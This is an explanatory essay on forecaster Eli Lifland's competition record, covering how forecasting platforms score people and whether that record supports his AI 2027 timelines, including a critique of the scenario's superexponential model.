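# Eli Lifland's forecasting track record and what it says about his AI forecasts

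## Eli Lifland, the forecasting platforms and how they score people

Eli Lifland is a forecaster who specialises in predicting how fast AI will improve. He is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He co-wrote AI 2027, the project's April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes the best humans at every cognitive task around the end of 2027. His background is in software and machine learning. He co-created TextAttack, a Python framework for making text inputs that fool AI models, and worked on the AI research assistant Elicit. He also co-founded Sage, the organisation behind the AI Village, and still advises it.

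Lifland's reputation for accuracy comes from competitions in which people put probabilities on elections, wars, trade figures and technology. He started the forecasting team Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, and it had about 15 members when he described it to Gooen in *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*. The team won early seasons on one forecasting platform, and Lifland is at or near the top of that platform's all-time leaderboard.

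AI 2027 combined Lifland's two careers. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 and towards the end specialised in forecasting when AI would reach its milestones and how quickly it would improve after that. Readers can use his competition record to help judge how much weight to give those forecasts, but the competition questions mostly settled within months, while the AI forecasts concern events years away that have no close precedent. Whether a good record on short-run questions supports forecasts about advanced AI depends in part on what the competition scores measure.

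### INFER and its neighbours

A forecasting platform collects probabilities from many people on questions with a definite answer and a deadline, and scores their forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes how this works on the platform where Lifland became known. A forecaster enters a probability from 0% to 100% with a short written rationale, and updates the forecast as news arrives. The staff say in advance how they will judge the answer, often by naming a data source, and they "resolve" the question once the answer is known. The platform also combines the individual forecasts into a crowd forecast. This starts as a plain mean, and the staff planned to give more weight later to people with better records.

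The questions were concrete. In 2025, for example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company on 31 May, and whether the United States would launch a kinetic strike against Iran before 1 August. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) noted that platforms running on the same software rarely ask about events more than two years away.

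INFER is the most convenient name for this platform, which three institutions have run under three names. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started it as CSET-Foretell, and its first season opened on 24 February 2020, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative records. It then moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which the US Defense Department funds, and became INFER, short for "INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk". According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme aimed to give US policymakers early warning about technology and geopolitics, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for it. By September 2024 it belonged to RAND, the policy research institute, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

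The site was still scoring questions in October 2025. RAND has since ended the programme and left a read-only archive, which lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and seven seasons for the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The competition in any one year was smaller than the total number of forecasters suggests, with 152 people ranked on the season leaderboard in 2020, 450 in 2022 and 167 in 2024.

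Three other sites come up in arguments about Lifland and his colleagues. Metaculus hosts questions on almost anything but concentrates on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The site uses the same Cultivate Labs software as INFER. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

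### The Brier score

INFER scored people with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

On a yes/no question, the score counts both outcomes, so it runs from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). Many textbook treatments, such as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, count only the "yes" side, which halves the score and gives a scale from 0 to 1. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second, so a Brier score means little unless the scale is given.

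The relative Brier score compares a forecaster with the crowd on the same question. If a forecaster says 80%, the crowd says 60% and the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and the crowd's is 0.32.

| | Forecaster at 80% | Crowd at 60% | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Event does not happen | 1.28 | 0.72 | +0.56 |

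A negative score means the forecaster beat the crowd. A miss hurts the score more than twice as much as a hit helps it, but the forecaster still comes out ahead on average whenever the true chance is above 70%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true chance is 80%, the score improves by an average of 0.08 per question. Even then, the forecaster would lose to the crowd on about one question in five, so a handful of questions isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

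The plain Brier score is what statisticians call "proper", meaning that nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The minimum is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 0.095 for an event with a 5% chance. So even a forecaster who knows the true chances gets a mediocre score on hard questions, while someone who answers only easy ones can score well without much skill. Comparing each person with others on the same question removes much of that problem.

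The platform's help page refers only to a comparison with "the crowd" and doesn't define the term. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the fullest account. It works through the score using data from tournaments that the three ran on two Cultivate Labs platforms. Each day, the software gives a Brier score to everyone with a standing forecast. It subtracts the median of those scores from each forecaster's own score and averages the differences over the days the forecaster was active. It then multiplies the average by the share of the question's life that those days cover.

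So the benchmark is the median of participants' scores, not the score of the crowd forecast that the site displayed. Sempere and Lawsen instead describe it as the aggregate's score in one place and as the average of the other forecasters' scores in another. They prove that under an average, anyone who copies the mean forecast gets a score of zero or better on every question, without knowing anything about it. With a median, that advantage mostly disappears, since copying the median forecast on a yes/no question earns a score of about zero. A median participant is also probably easier to beat than a crowd forecast weighted towards the best forecasters, so a negative score on INFER does not show that someone beat the best available aggregate.

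The last step in the formula rewards forecasting early. Schuler and colleagues give the example of a two-day question that resolves yes, with opinion split evenly between 75% and 25%. Someone who says 75% on both days scores −0.5 (lower is better), while someone who makes the same forecast only on the second day scores −0.25. The penalty for an early mistake doubles in the same way. They think this is backwards, because an error made with less information is more forgivable. A forecaster's position on a leaderboard therefore partly reflects diligence as well as judgement.

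### Adding up the scores

INFER's leaderboards ranked people by their total score. The help page calls the score "cumulative", and Sempere and Lawsen confirm that CSET-Foretell summed relative Brier scores over questions. A skipped question adds zero. Suppose Ann beats the crowd by 0.05 a question on 100 questions, and Ben beats it by 0.10 on 20. Ann finishes on −5 and Ben on −2. Lower scores are better, so Ann ranks above Ben, although he beat the crowd by twice as much per question. A high rank is therefore evidence of both skill and answering many questions, but the rank alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

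Smaller boards have the opposite weakness, because one bold forecast that proves right can nearly match months of steady work. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, in a listing from late 2024, the leader had −0.93 from 21 questions, the runner-up had −0.82 from two, and third place had −0.76 from one. A bold forecast can also go badly wrong. One forecaster scored +1.646 on the Iran question and would need seven gains like the −0.24 above to offset it.

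Ranking by average would not obviously be better, because it would tempt people to answer only where they expect to beat the crowd by a wide margin. If the crowd's forecast is already 5%, someone who knows the event won't happen gains only 0.005 on the 0 to 2 scale, so answering would lower a good average. Ranking by sum at least encourages good forecasters to answer the questions that policymakers want answered.

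Sempere and Lawsen found a more serious flaw in the weighting by days, which makes the score improper. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of running for a full year and resolving no. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by opening at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%, and dropping to zero afterwards. Many real questions have this structure, such as whether a leader will leave office by some date.

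A user called @yagudin, then in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds before January 2025: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." He added that it could only resolve negatively years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was on a team with him, present this as an example of a forecaster no longer reporting his true probabilities. It is only one comment on one question, but it is hard to dismiss because it comes from Samotsvety's own circle and from the platform on which the team built its record.

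In Sempere and Lawsen's examples, exaggeration improved a score by roughly 10% to 20%. Good Judgment's top forecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival research team in the IARPA tournament, so Sempere and Lawsen concluded that Good Judgment would have won anyway. By the same reasoning, such tactics would be less likely to explain a wide lead on INFER than a narrow one.

### Log scores, calibration and "superforecasters"

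Metaculus builds its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The log score is proper, like the plain Brier score, but it penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer far more heavily. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The worst possible Brier score is 2, while the log score for a forecast of 0% on something that then happens would be minus infinity. Metaculus therefore limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

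Metaculus also uses the log score to calculate a Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Since March 2024 it has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, so answering more questions helps there too. Metaculus avoids the early-closing flaw by counting the remaining days as zeros in the average when a question resolves ahead of schedule. As a result, people who correctly predicted an early surprise sometimes complain about how few points they got.

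Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If three in ten questions on a site resolve yes, someone who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Brier and log scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

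People who do well by these measures are often called superforecasters. The word is used loosely for anyone with an excellent forecasting record, but strictly it is a title that Good Judgment awards. The company recruits from the top 2% of forecasters on Good Judgment Open, and Sempere and Lawsen add that a candidate needs more than 100 predictions there. Samotsvety has members of both kinds. Its *Team achievements* lists Sam Glover as a Good Judgment Superforecaster, while for Molly Hickman it gives placings on INFER. In its biography of Lifland, the AI Futures Project cites his INFER ranking and does not mention the Good Judgment title.

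## What the leaderboards show

Lifland's best results came on INFER. Samotsvety listed him as first on the all-time leaderboard on 4 February 2024, with Sempere second. INFER kept scoring questions after that, so the order may have changed before it closed. He did most of his forecasting there in the 2020 and 2021 seasons, but the all-time board is cumulative, so he kept his total after he cut back.

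### Where the INFER lead came from

The RAND Forecasting Initiative published Lifland's score on each question. The table lists some of his larger gains and losses. A negative score means he did better than the median participant.

| Question | Closed | Relative Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Will Chen Min'er be on China's Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022? | Jan 2023 | −0.426 |
| How many top Chinese chipmakers will face new export controls in 2021? | Jan 2022 | −0.291 |
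| How much will facial recognition companies raise in late 2020? | Feb 2021 | −0.269 |
| How much will the US trade with China in 2021? | Mar 2022 | −0.268 |
| How many US job postings will require machine learning skills in late 2021? | Jan 2022 | −0.207 |
| Will Nvidia acquire Arm by 31 March 2022? | Feb 2022 | −0.188 |
| Will Russia invade Ukraine by the end of 2022? | Feb 2022 | −0.130 |
| How many AI papers will appear on a major preprint server in late 2021? | Jan 2022 | +0.072 |
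| What share of US AI publications will have a Chinese co-author in 2021? | Jan 2022 | +0.091 |
| How many new H-1B visas will the five biggest tech companies get in fiscal 2022? | Dec 2022 | +0.161 |
| What share of O-1 visas will go to Chinese nationals in the third quarter of 2020? | Oct 2020 | +0.223 |

On the 36 questions that the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists for him as closing between January 2022 and September 2023, he beat the median participant 25 times and lost 11 times. His scores total −2.34, an average of −0.065 per question. Sempere and Lawsen observed in 2021 that good forecasters tend to score −0.05 or better, and his average is better than that. It is also about three standard errors from zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. However, that calculation treats the questions as independent, and four of them concerned the same reshuffle of China's leadership.

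Eight of the 36 questions account for 87% of Lifland's total score. The other 28 add up to only −0.30, and on most of them he was close to the crowd. His lead therefore comes from a few questions where he disagreed sharply with the typical participant and was right.

He did less well in his first season. His total score was −0.29 on the last 20 questions that the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists for him in 2020. His loss on the O-1 visa question cancelled most of his gain on the facial recognition question.

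These numbers give little support to the suspicion that Samotsvety gamed the scoring. Lifland's teammate @yagudin had hoped for "a lot of points" from the question about an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The question closed in September 2023, and Lifland gained 0.019 on it, which barely helped his rank. One result can't rule out exaggeration on other questions.

Nearly all the questions were about geopolitics, trade and technology policy. Those about AI usually involved counting things such as papers, job postings, press releases or news stories, and none were about what AI systems would be able to do. Lifland's results on the AI questions were mixed. He did well on job postings and on the share of AI news that was about privacy and security (−0.205), but did worse than the median on three of the four questions about AI publications that closed in January 2022.

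### The competition he faced

The early field was inexperienced. For *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) interviewed some of the top 1% to 2% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell. She worked for Cultivate Labs, the platform's software company. Two of the four forecasters she named had never actively made probability forecasts before, including Molly Hickman, who later joined Samotsvety.

Lifland came first in 2021 against a stronger field than in the first season. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked 397 people, up from 152, including about 50 paid "Pro Forecasters". As Pineda explained in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (2021), the organisers mostly chose people who had scored well on at least ten questions in the first season, and kept a few places for people who ranked highly on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. The Pros took a training course and spent at least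 ten hours a month forecasting. According to INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022), they made 45% of all forecasts that season and were more accurate than the wider crowd.

The Pros beat the crowd by some of their widest margins on China and technology, and INFER gave the question about Chinese chipmakers as an example from that category. Lifland's −0.291 on the chipmaker question was his second-largest gain of the season. If dozens of other careful forecasters also beat the median easily on that question, part of his gain reflects a weak median. A comparison with the Pros alone would be a harder test, but his published question scores don't include one.

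Lifland also forecast as part of a team. Sempere told Pineda that the three teammates picked two questions a week, researched them separately and then argued about them for around an hour on Sundays. They rarely started from the same estimate. The Good Judgment Project found that teams who debated their forecasts did better than people working alone, so Lifland's individual rank partly reflects the team's work, and the three members' finishes near the top aren't independent pieces of evidence.

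### Two versions of Samotsvety's record

Samotsvety came first among teams in 2020 and 2021, but it has published different figures for the 2021 win. The table compares a September 2022 version of the team's page (Samotsvety 2022) with the current one.

| | September 2022 | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: Samotsvety | −0.912 | −0.912 |
| 2020: second-best team | −0.062 | −0.062 |
| 2021: Samotsvety | −2.43 | −3.259 |
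| 2021: second-best team | −1.039 | −0.889 |
| 2021: Pro Forecasters | +0.064 | −0.267 |
| 2020: members' individual ranks | 5th, 6th, 7th | 5th, 6th, 7th |
| 2021: members' individual ranks | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th |

Late-closing questions probably explain the 2021 figures. According to Cultivate Labs' *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021), the new leaderboard would cover questions resolved between April and December of that year. In practice, the platform counted questions towards the 2021 season long after it ended. Seven of Lifland's closed after mid-September 2022, when Samotsvety wrote the earlier version, and together they improved his score by 0.53, mostly because of the question about Chen Min'er. The team's score improved by 0.83 over the same period. The two numbers don't have to match, because a team's score needn't be the sum of its members' scores, but the change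 is in the right direction and of a plausible size.

Other people's scores changed too. Hickman was second for 2021 with −1.684 in the earlier version and is fourth with −1.624 in the current one. The Pros' team score for the 2022 season was −0.779 on 22 December, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), and −1.04 in the platform's account of the season the following March. A season score on INFER is therefore only meaningful with a date. Samotsvety's 2021 score was more than twice as good as the runner-up's in both versions of the 2021 figures.

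The individual ranks for 2020 are harder to reconcile. Both versions put the team's members fifth, sixth and seventh, but Lifland's own entry on the current page, dated February 2024, lists him first in "seasons one and two individually". Late questions can't explain the difference, because the last of his 2020 questions closed on 1 April 2021. Some accounts may have disappeared from the leaderboard, since Pineda counted more than 500 people with scores in November 2020 and the leaderboard later ranked only 152 for that season. But this is a guess, and Hickman's eighth place for 2020 in both versions counts against it unless her entry is out of date. It is safer to say that Lifland finished in the top seven in 2020 and first in 2021.

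Samotsvety was leading the 2022 season that September, even though its members were forecasting less, and it probably finished first. INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023) lists the Pros as the second-best team, which is consistent with Samotsvety finishing first. The top individual that season was a Pro, username Cassandra.

Winning more than once matters because a single first place depends a lot on luck. Five of the 15 top scorers in the 2022 edition of the blog Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest entered again the next year. They finished on average in the 88th percentile, or 395th place. *Who Predicted 2023?*, the blog's report on the results, concluded that most winners are at about the 90th percentile of skill and that the rest is luck. Five people is a tiny sample, but the reasoning holds for any contest with a large field. Samotsvety won its second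 contest by a wide margin against stronger opposition, which luck explains much less well.

### Choosing the questions

Relative scoring rewards forecasters for finding questions on which the crowd is badly wrong. Suppose that a forecaster knows the true chance of an event, *q*, and that the median participant says *c*. On the 0 to 2 scale, the forecaster's expected gain is

2(*q* − *c*)²

The gain grows with the square of the crowd's error. If the crowd is off by 30 percentage points on a question, the gain is 0.18, and if it is off by 5 points, the gain is 0.005. Somebody with a few hours a week would gain more by finding one question of the first kind than by answering 30 of the second.

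Spotting such errors is a skill that helps people who read the crowd's forecasts. But a score earned this way overstates how much the forecaster would beat the crowd on questions someone else picked.

On Good Judgment Open, Lifland had a Brier score of 0.23 in 2022 over 139 questions, better than the median of 0.301 for other forecasters. He was pleased with the result but thought the gap was somewhat inflated, because tips from other forecasters sometimes led him to choose questions on which the crowd seemed very wrong. His probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, though he may have slightly overestimated how likely events were.

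Even the plain Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be selective about which questions they answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who wants a low average should skip questions whose probability is too close to 50%, even when they know the probability exactly. For a forecaster with a score of 0.23, that means skipping any question with a probability between about 13% and 87%. Comparing forecasters with the median corrects for this, but not for choosing questions where the crowd is wrong.

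Lifland leads his Samotsvety teammates on INFER but not on Good Judgment Open. Samotsvety divides each member's Good Judgment Open score by the median, and a lower ratio is better. Lifland's ratio is 0.76, while Jonathan Mann's is 0.63, Yagudin's 0.67 and Sempere's 0.71. Eight of the 12 members with a listed ratio did better than he did. The members answered different questions at different times, so the ranking is rough, but it gives no sign that he is the best forecaster in the group. He probably placed first on INFER partly because he forecast a lot there.

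Profit on Manifold depends on choosing which markets to bet on. Lifland was 13th by profit in 2022, having turned 1,000 units of play money into 8,420 since February. Some of his biggest profits came from moving basketball markets to match the odds at real-money bookmakers, which required him to notice the differences but not to forecast the games himself. He also profited from a mispriced market on a high school science contest. The win he thought reflected real insight was a bet that Carrick Flynn would lose a Democratic primary.

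Samotsvety's best-known bet, that Russia would invade Ukraine, has a similar weakness as evidence, because one bet can't show how often the team would be right. The team was right about something important that many people got wrong. In September 2022 it was fourth on Insight Prediction, a new prediction market, and it attributed this to that one large bet. Lifland's score on INFER's version of the question was good but not exceptional.

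### Metaculus and the COVID errors

Metaculus provides a partial check on this, because Lifland tried to forecast nearly every question on the site for about a year. He ranked ninth on its overall leaderboard in 2022, which he attributed to that volume. The points system then favored active users. Sempere and Lawsen wrote that forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. Lawsen, who was in the top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast. At least one member of the top ten had done worse than the community per question.

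Metaculus has since replaced the points board with two new ones. One ranks people by their average Peer score, and the other by how far they beat chance in total. Lifland's ninth place was on the old board, so it doesn't show where he ranks on either new one.

His accuracy is more informative than his rank. Metaculus scores based on forecasts at question close put him roughly level with the community forecast. This is a tougher comparison than the one he won on INFER, which was only against the median participant. Matching an aggregate across almost every topic on the site is a strong result for one person. It also suggests that someone who could see the community forecast would have gained little, on average, by switching to his.

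Lifland was well calibrated on yes/no questions, and almost everything he put below 5% or above 95% turned out as he expected. He was worse on questions with a numerical answer, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. Too many of the true answers fell in the tails of his distributions, which means he gave extreme outcomes too little probability.

Lifland came second in a tournament that Metaculus ran with *The Economist* on the news of 2021. He also won Metaculus's Salk tournament, on COVID vaccines, and a short COVID contest, then finished 12th in the next one.

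Lifland consistently underestimated the waves of COVID that followed the first, especially once much of the population had been vaccinated or infected. He later blamed a naive model of herd immunity, in which the virus would run out of people to infect. That model didn't sufficiently account for more transmissible variants, reinfection and the virus's ability to evade vaccines. When Metaculus asked when the United States would pass one million COVID deaths, he put his forecast as late as the site allowed and lost 212 points.

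These errors came from one mistake about how the pandemic worked, which Lifland repeated on each question that depended on it. On a calibration chart, they can look like separate mistakes. Lifland thought afterwards that he should have studied past pandemics more closely and trusted simple models less.

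## Does the record support the AI forecasts?

The people behind AI 2027 used Lifland's record to introduce the scenario. The author note, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has one line on Lifland, which mentions his first place on INFER's all-time leaderboard. AI 2027 also lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in livelier prose, called Lifland "a superforecaster". He is one only in the loose sense, since Samotsvety's list of achievements includes no Good Judgment title for him.

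Others have been just as generous. A *New York Times* article, listed in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, credits Lifland with "a track record of accurately forecasting world events". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told listeners that Lifland was "plausibly described as just the best forecaster in the world". Earlier, after Samotsvety's INFER win, Alexander wrote that if tournaments exist to show whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". Samotsvety quotes his praise at the top of its home page.

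The *Times* description is fair. Patel's is hard to reconcile with the results on Good Judgment Open, where most of Lifland's teammates did better than he did. Alexander's conclusion is the relevant one for AI, because a tournament can only show whom to trust on the kinds of questions it included.

### Samotsvety's own AI forecasts

Samotsvety has published two sets of forecasts about advanced AI. For the first, Samotsvety (2022), Lifland surveyed 11 members, including himself. He dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the team. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

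| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

AGI here meant roughly AI cheap and capable enough to transform the economy as much as a full substitute for human labour would. The forecasts for transformative AI and takeover were conditional on no other catastrophe coming first. The five were slightly more confident than the whole group that transformative AI would arrive this century, but gave takeover little more than half the probability that the whole group did. With only five people, one or two answers could account for these differences.

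In Samotsvety (2023), eight members of the team forecast when AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. On average they gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their median years averaged 2041. Four months earlier, the team had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, almost the same chance it now gave for the next seven. The definition had changed, which probably explains some of the increase. The team attributed the increase to more time to think, less reliance on sceptical priors and experience with the latest AI systems.

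Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and rated Samotsvety's the best of those based on judgment, without necessarily endorsing its conclusions. Samotsvety warned that its record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, and that members who found AI important may have been more likely to take part in its AI forecasting.

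### Why a record should count

There is good evidence that forecasting skill is real and lasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews research on what distinguishes accurate forecasters. In one study of 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves. Accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Leaderboard ranks were less stable from one season to the next, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.44, but still far from random.

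Some of this skill seems to come from habits that would help on any subject. Accurate forecasters update often and in small steps. People who made larger changes to their forecasts on one set of questions tended to make larger errors later on another set (a correlation of 0.45). News about AI arrives every week, so someone who responds to it steadily should have an advantage over someone who ignores it for a year and then changes their forecast sharply.

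The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is more directly relevant because it compared their calibration across time horizons and subjects. The correlation was 0.53 between short-term and long-term questions, and 0.39 between questions inside and outside their specialty.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.53 means that the best guess for someone at the 98th percentile in short-term calibration is about the 86th percentile in long-term calibration. With a correlation of 0.39, the best guess for someone at the 98th percentile in their own specialty is about the 79th percentile outside it. The right figure may be lower still for forecasts about advanced AI, which change both the subject and the horizon. But luck affects all these scores, which makes the underlying relationship look weaker than it is. Either way, someone with an excellent record on short-run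 questions is probably above average at forecasting AI, though unlikely to be the best.

That is still more than most commentators on AI can offer. Tetlock found that the experts most in demand with the media and policymakers tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed one study that found no relationship between researchers' citation records and their accuracy, and another that found only a weak one. Jason Matheny of RAND, which ran INFER at the time, told Vox that he admired Samotsvety's commitment to scoring itself, which he called rare among institutions. If two equally well-informed people disagree about AI, it makes sense to lean towards the one who has kept a record of how accurate their forecasts were.

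But they are rarely equally well informed, and Lifland put knowledge of the subject first. In the 2022 post he ranked whose forecasts of AI risk he would defer to. He ranked individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the question highest, such as the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, followed by Samotsvety's combined forecast and then a combined forecast from superforecasters. He gave little weight to Metaculus on AI, mainly because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's long report on the subject.

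Lifland has also questioned whether generalist forecasters usually do better than domain experts. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that superforecasters seem to outperform experts systematically, Lifland, posting as elifland, replied, "I don't think this has been established." So he claims less for forecasting records than some of his admirers do. His own case for being heard on AI rests on both his forecasting record and his years of work on the subject.

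### From geopolitics to AI

The best evidence on whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI comes from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI progress. For those four, the table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

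| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by much more. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, but on AI they were clearly worse.

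The experts may have done better on AI because they expect technology in general to advance quickly, rather than because they understood AI better. On the climate questions, both they and the superforecasters expected green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to progress faster than they did, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50.

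Either way, the result weakens any defense of an AI forecast that relies on success on other subjects, because the superforecasters had excellent records too. It gives much less support to the view that Lifland and his colleagues expect too much too soon, because the superforecasters' mistake was to expect too little. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the same tournament, compares the superforecasters' forecasts with Samotsvety's. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that its version of AGI would exist by then. The questions are too similar for their differences to explain a gap that large, and the surprises so far count against the lower number.

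Benchmark results don't establish the higher forecast. AI can do well on an exam long before it can do a job, so a forecaster could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that automating AI research will take decades.

Lifland can also reply that he is an AI specialist. He worked in AI research before he turned to forecasting AI full-time. That expertise is a good reason to expect him to do better than the tournament's superforecasters. But his INFER rank adds little to that reason, because none of the INFER questions examined above were about what AI systems would be able to do.

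### From months to decades

There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts because few people have made them and waited for the outcomes. PredictionBook, a public site where hobbyists record predictions, is one of the better sources, but only 1,369 of a sample of 47,548 forecasts were for more than five years ahead. Oddly, these had a better (lower) average Brier score than forecasts for the coming year, 0.140 compared with 0.162 on the 0 to 1 scale.

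This doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict, because the long-range questions were different questions, and many were about dramatic events that were never likely. For any one question, forecasts tend to get better as the deadline approaches. People on both PredictionBook and Metaculus also overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, and this bias seemed to grow for events further in the future. That would be a reason to lower the probabilities that AI forecasts give to dramatic change, although the benchmark results above show the opposite error.

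The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether people who were accurate on the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament held distinctive views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so trusting the people with the best short-run scores would not favour either high or low estimates of the risk from AI. The result can't show whether accurate forecasters will be right about 2100, since nobody knows the answers yet.

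Nobody has a long-run record on advanced AI, so short-run evidence is all there is. Tetlock's correlation of 0.53 suggests that it is worth something. AI 2027 also treats its earlier forecasts as more predictable than its later ones. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research, and the scenario calls the resulting dynamics "inherently much less predictable". It says the stretch from automating research engineers to surpassing humans at everything could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. A record built on questions that settle within months gives some support to the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but very little to the later ones that made the scenario famous.

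### The forecaster and the model

The AI 2027 timelines forecast came with a model, which can be judged separately from Lifland's track record. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected most strongly to one of its assumptions about how quickly AI would learn to do longer tasks.

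The model used the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete 80% of the time. It started at 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an endless series of doublings is then

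4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, no matter where it starts. When a Reddit user started the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for superhuman coders was 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The curve was not meant to be used all the way to infinity, and titotal accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation for a while. But titotal found little evidence for this curve, and drew it alongside five others that could be defended with the same data. Across the six curves, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

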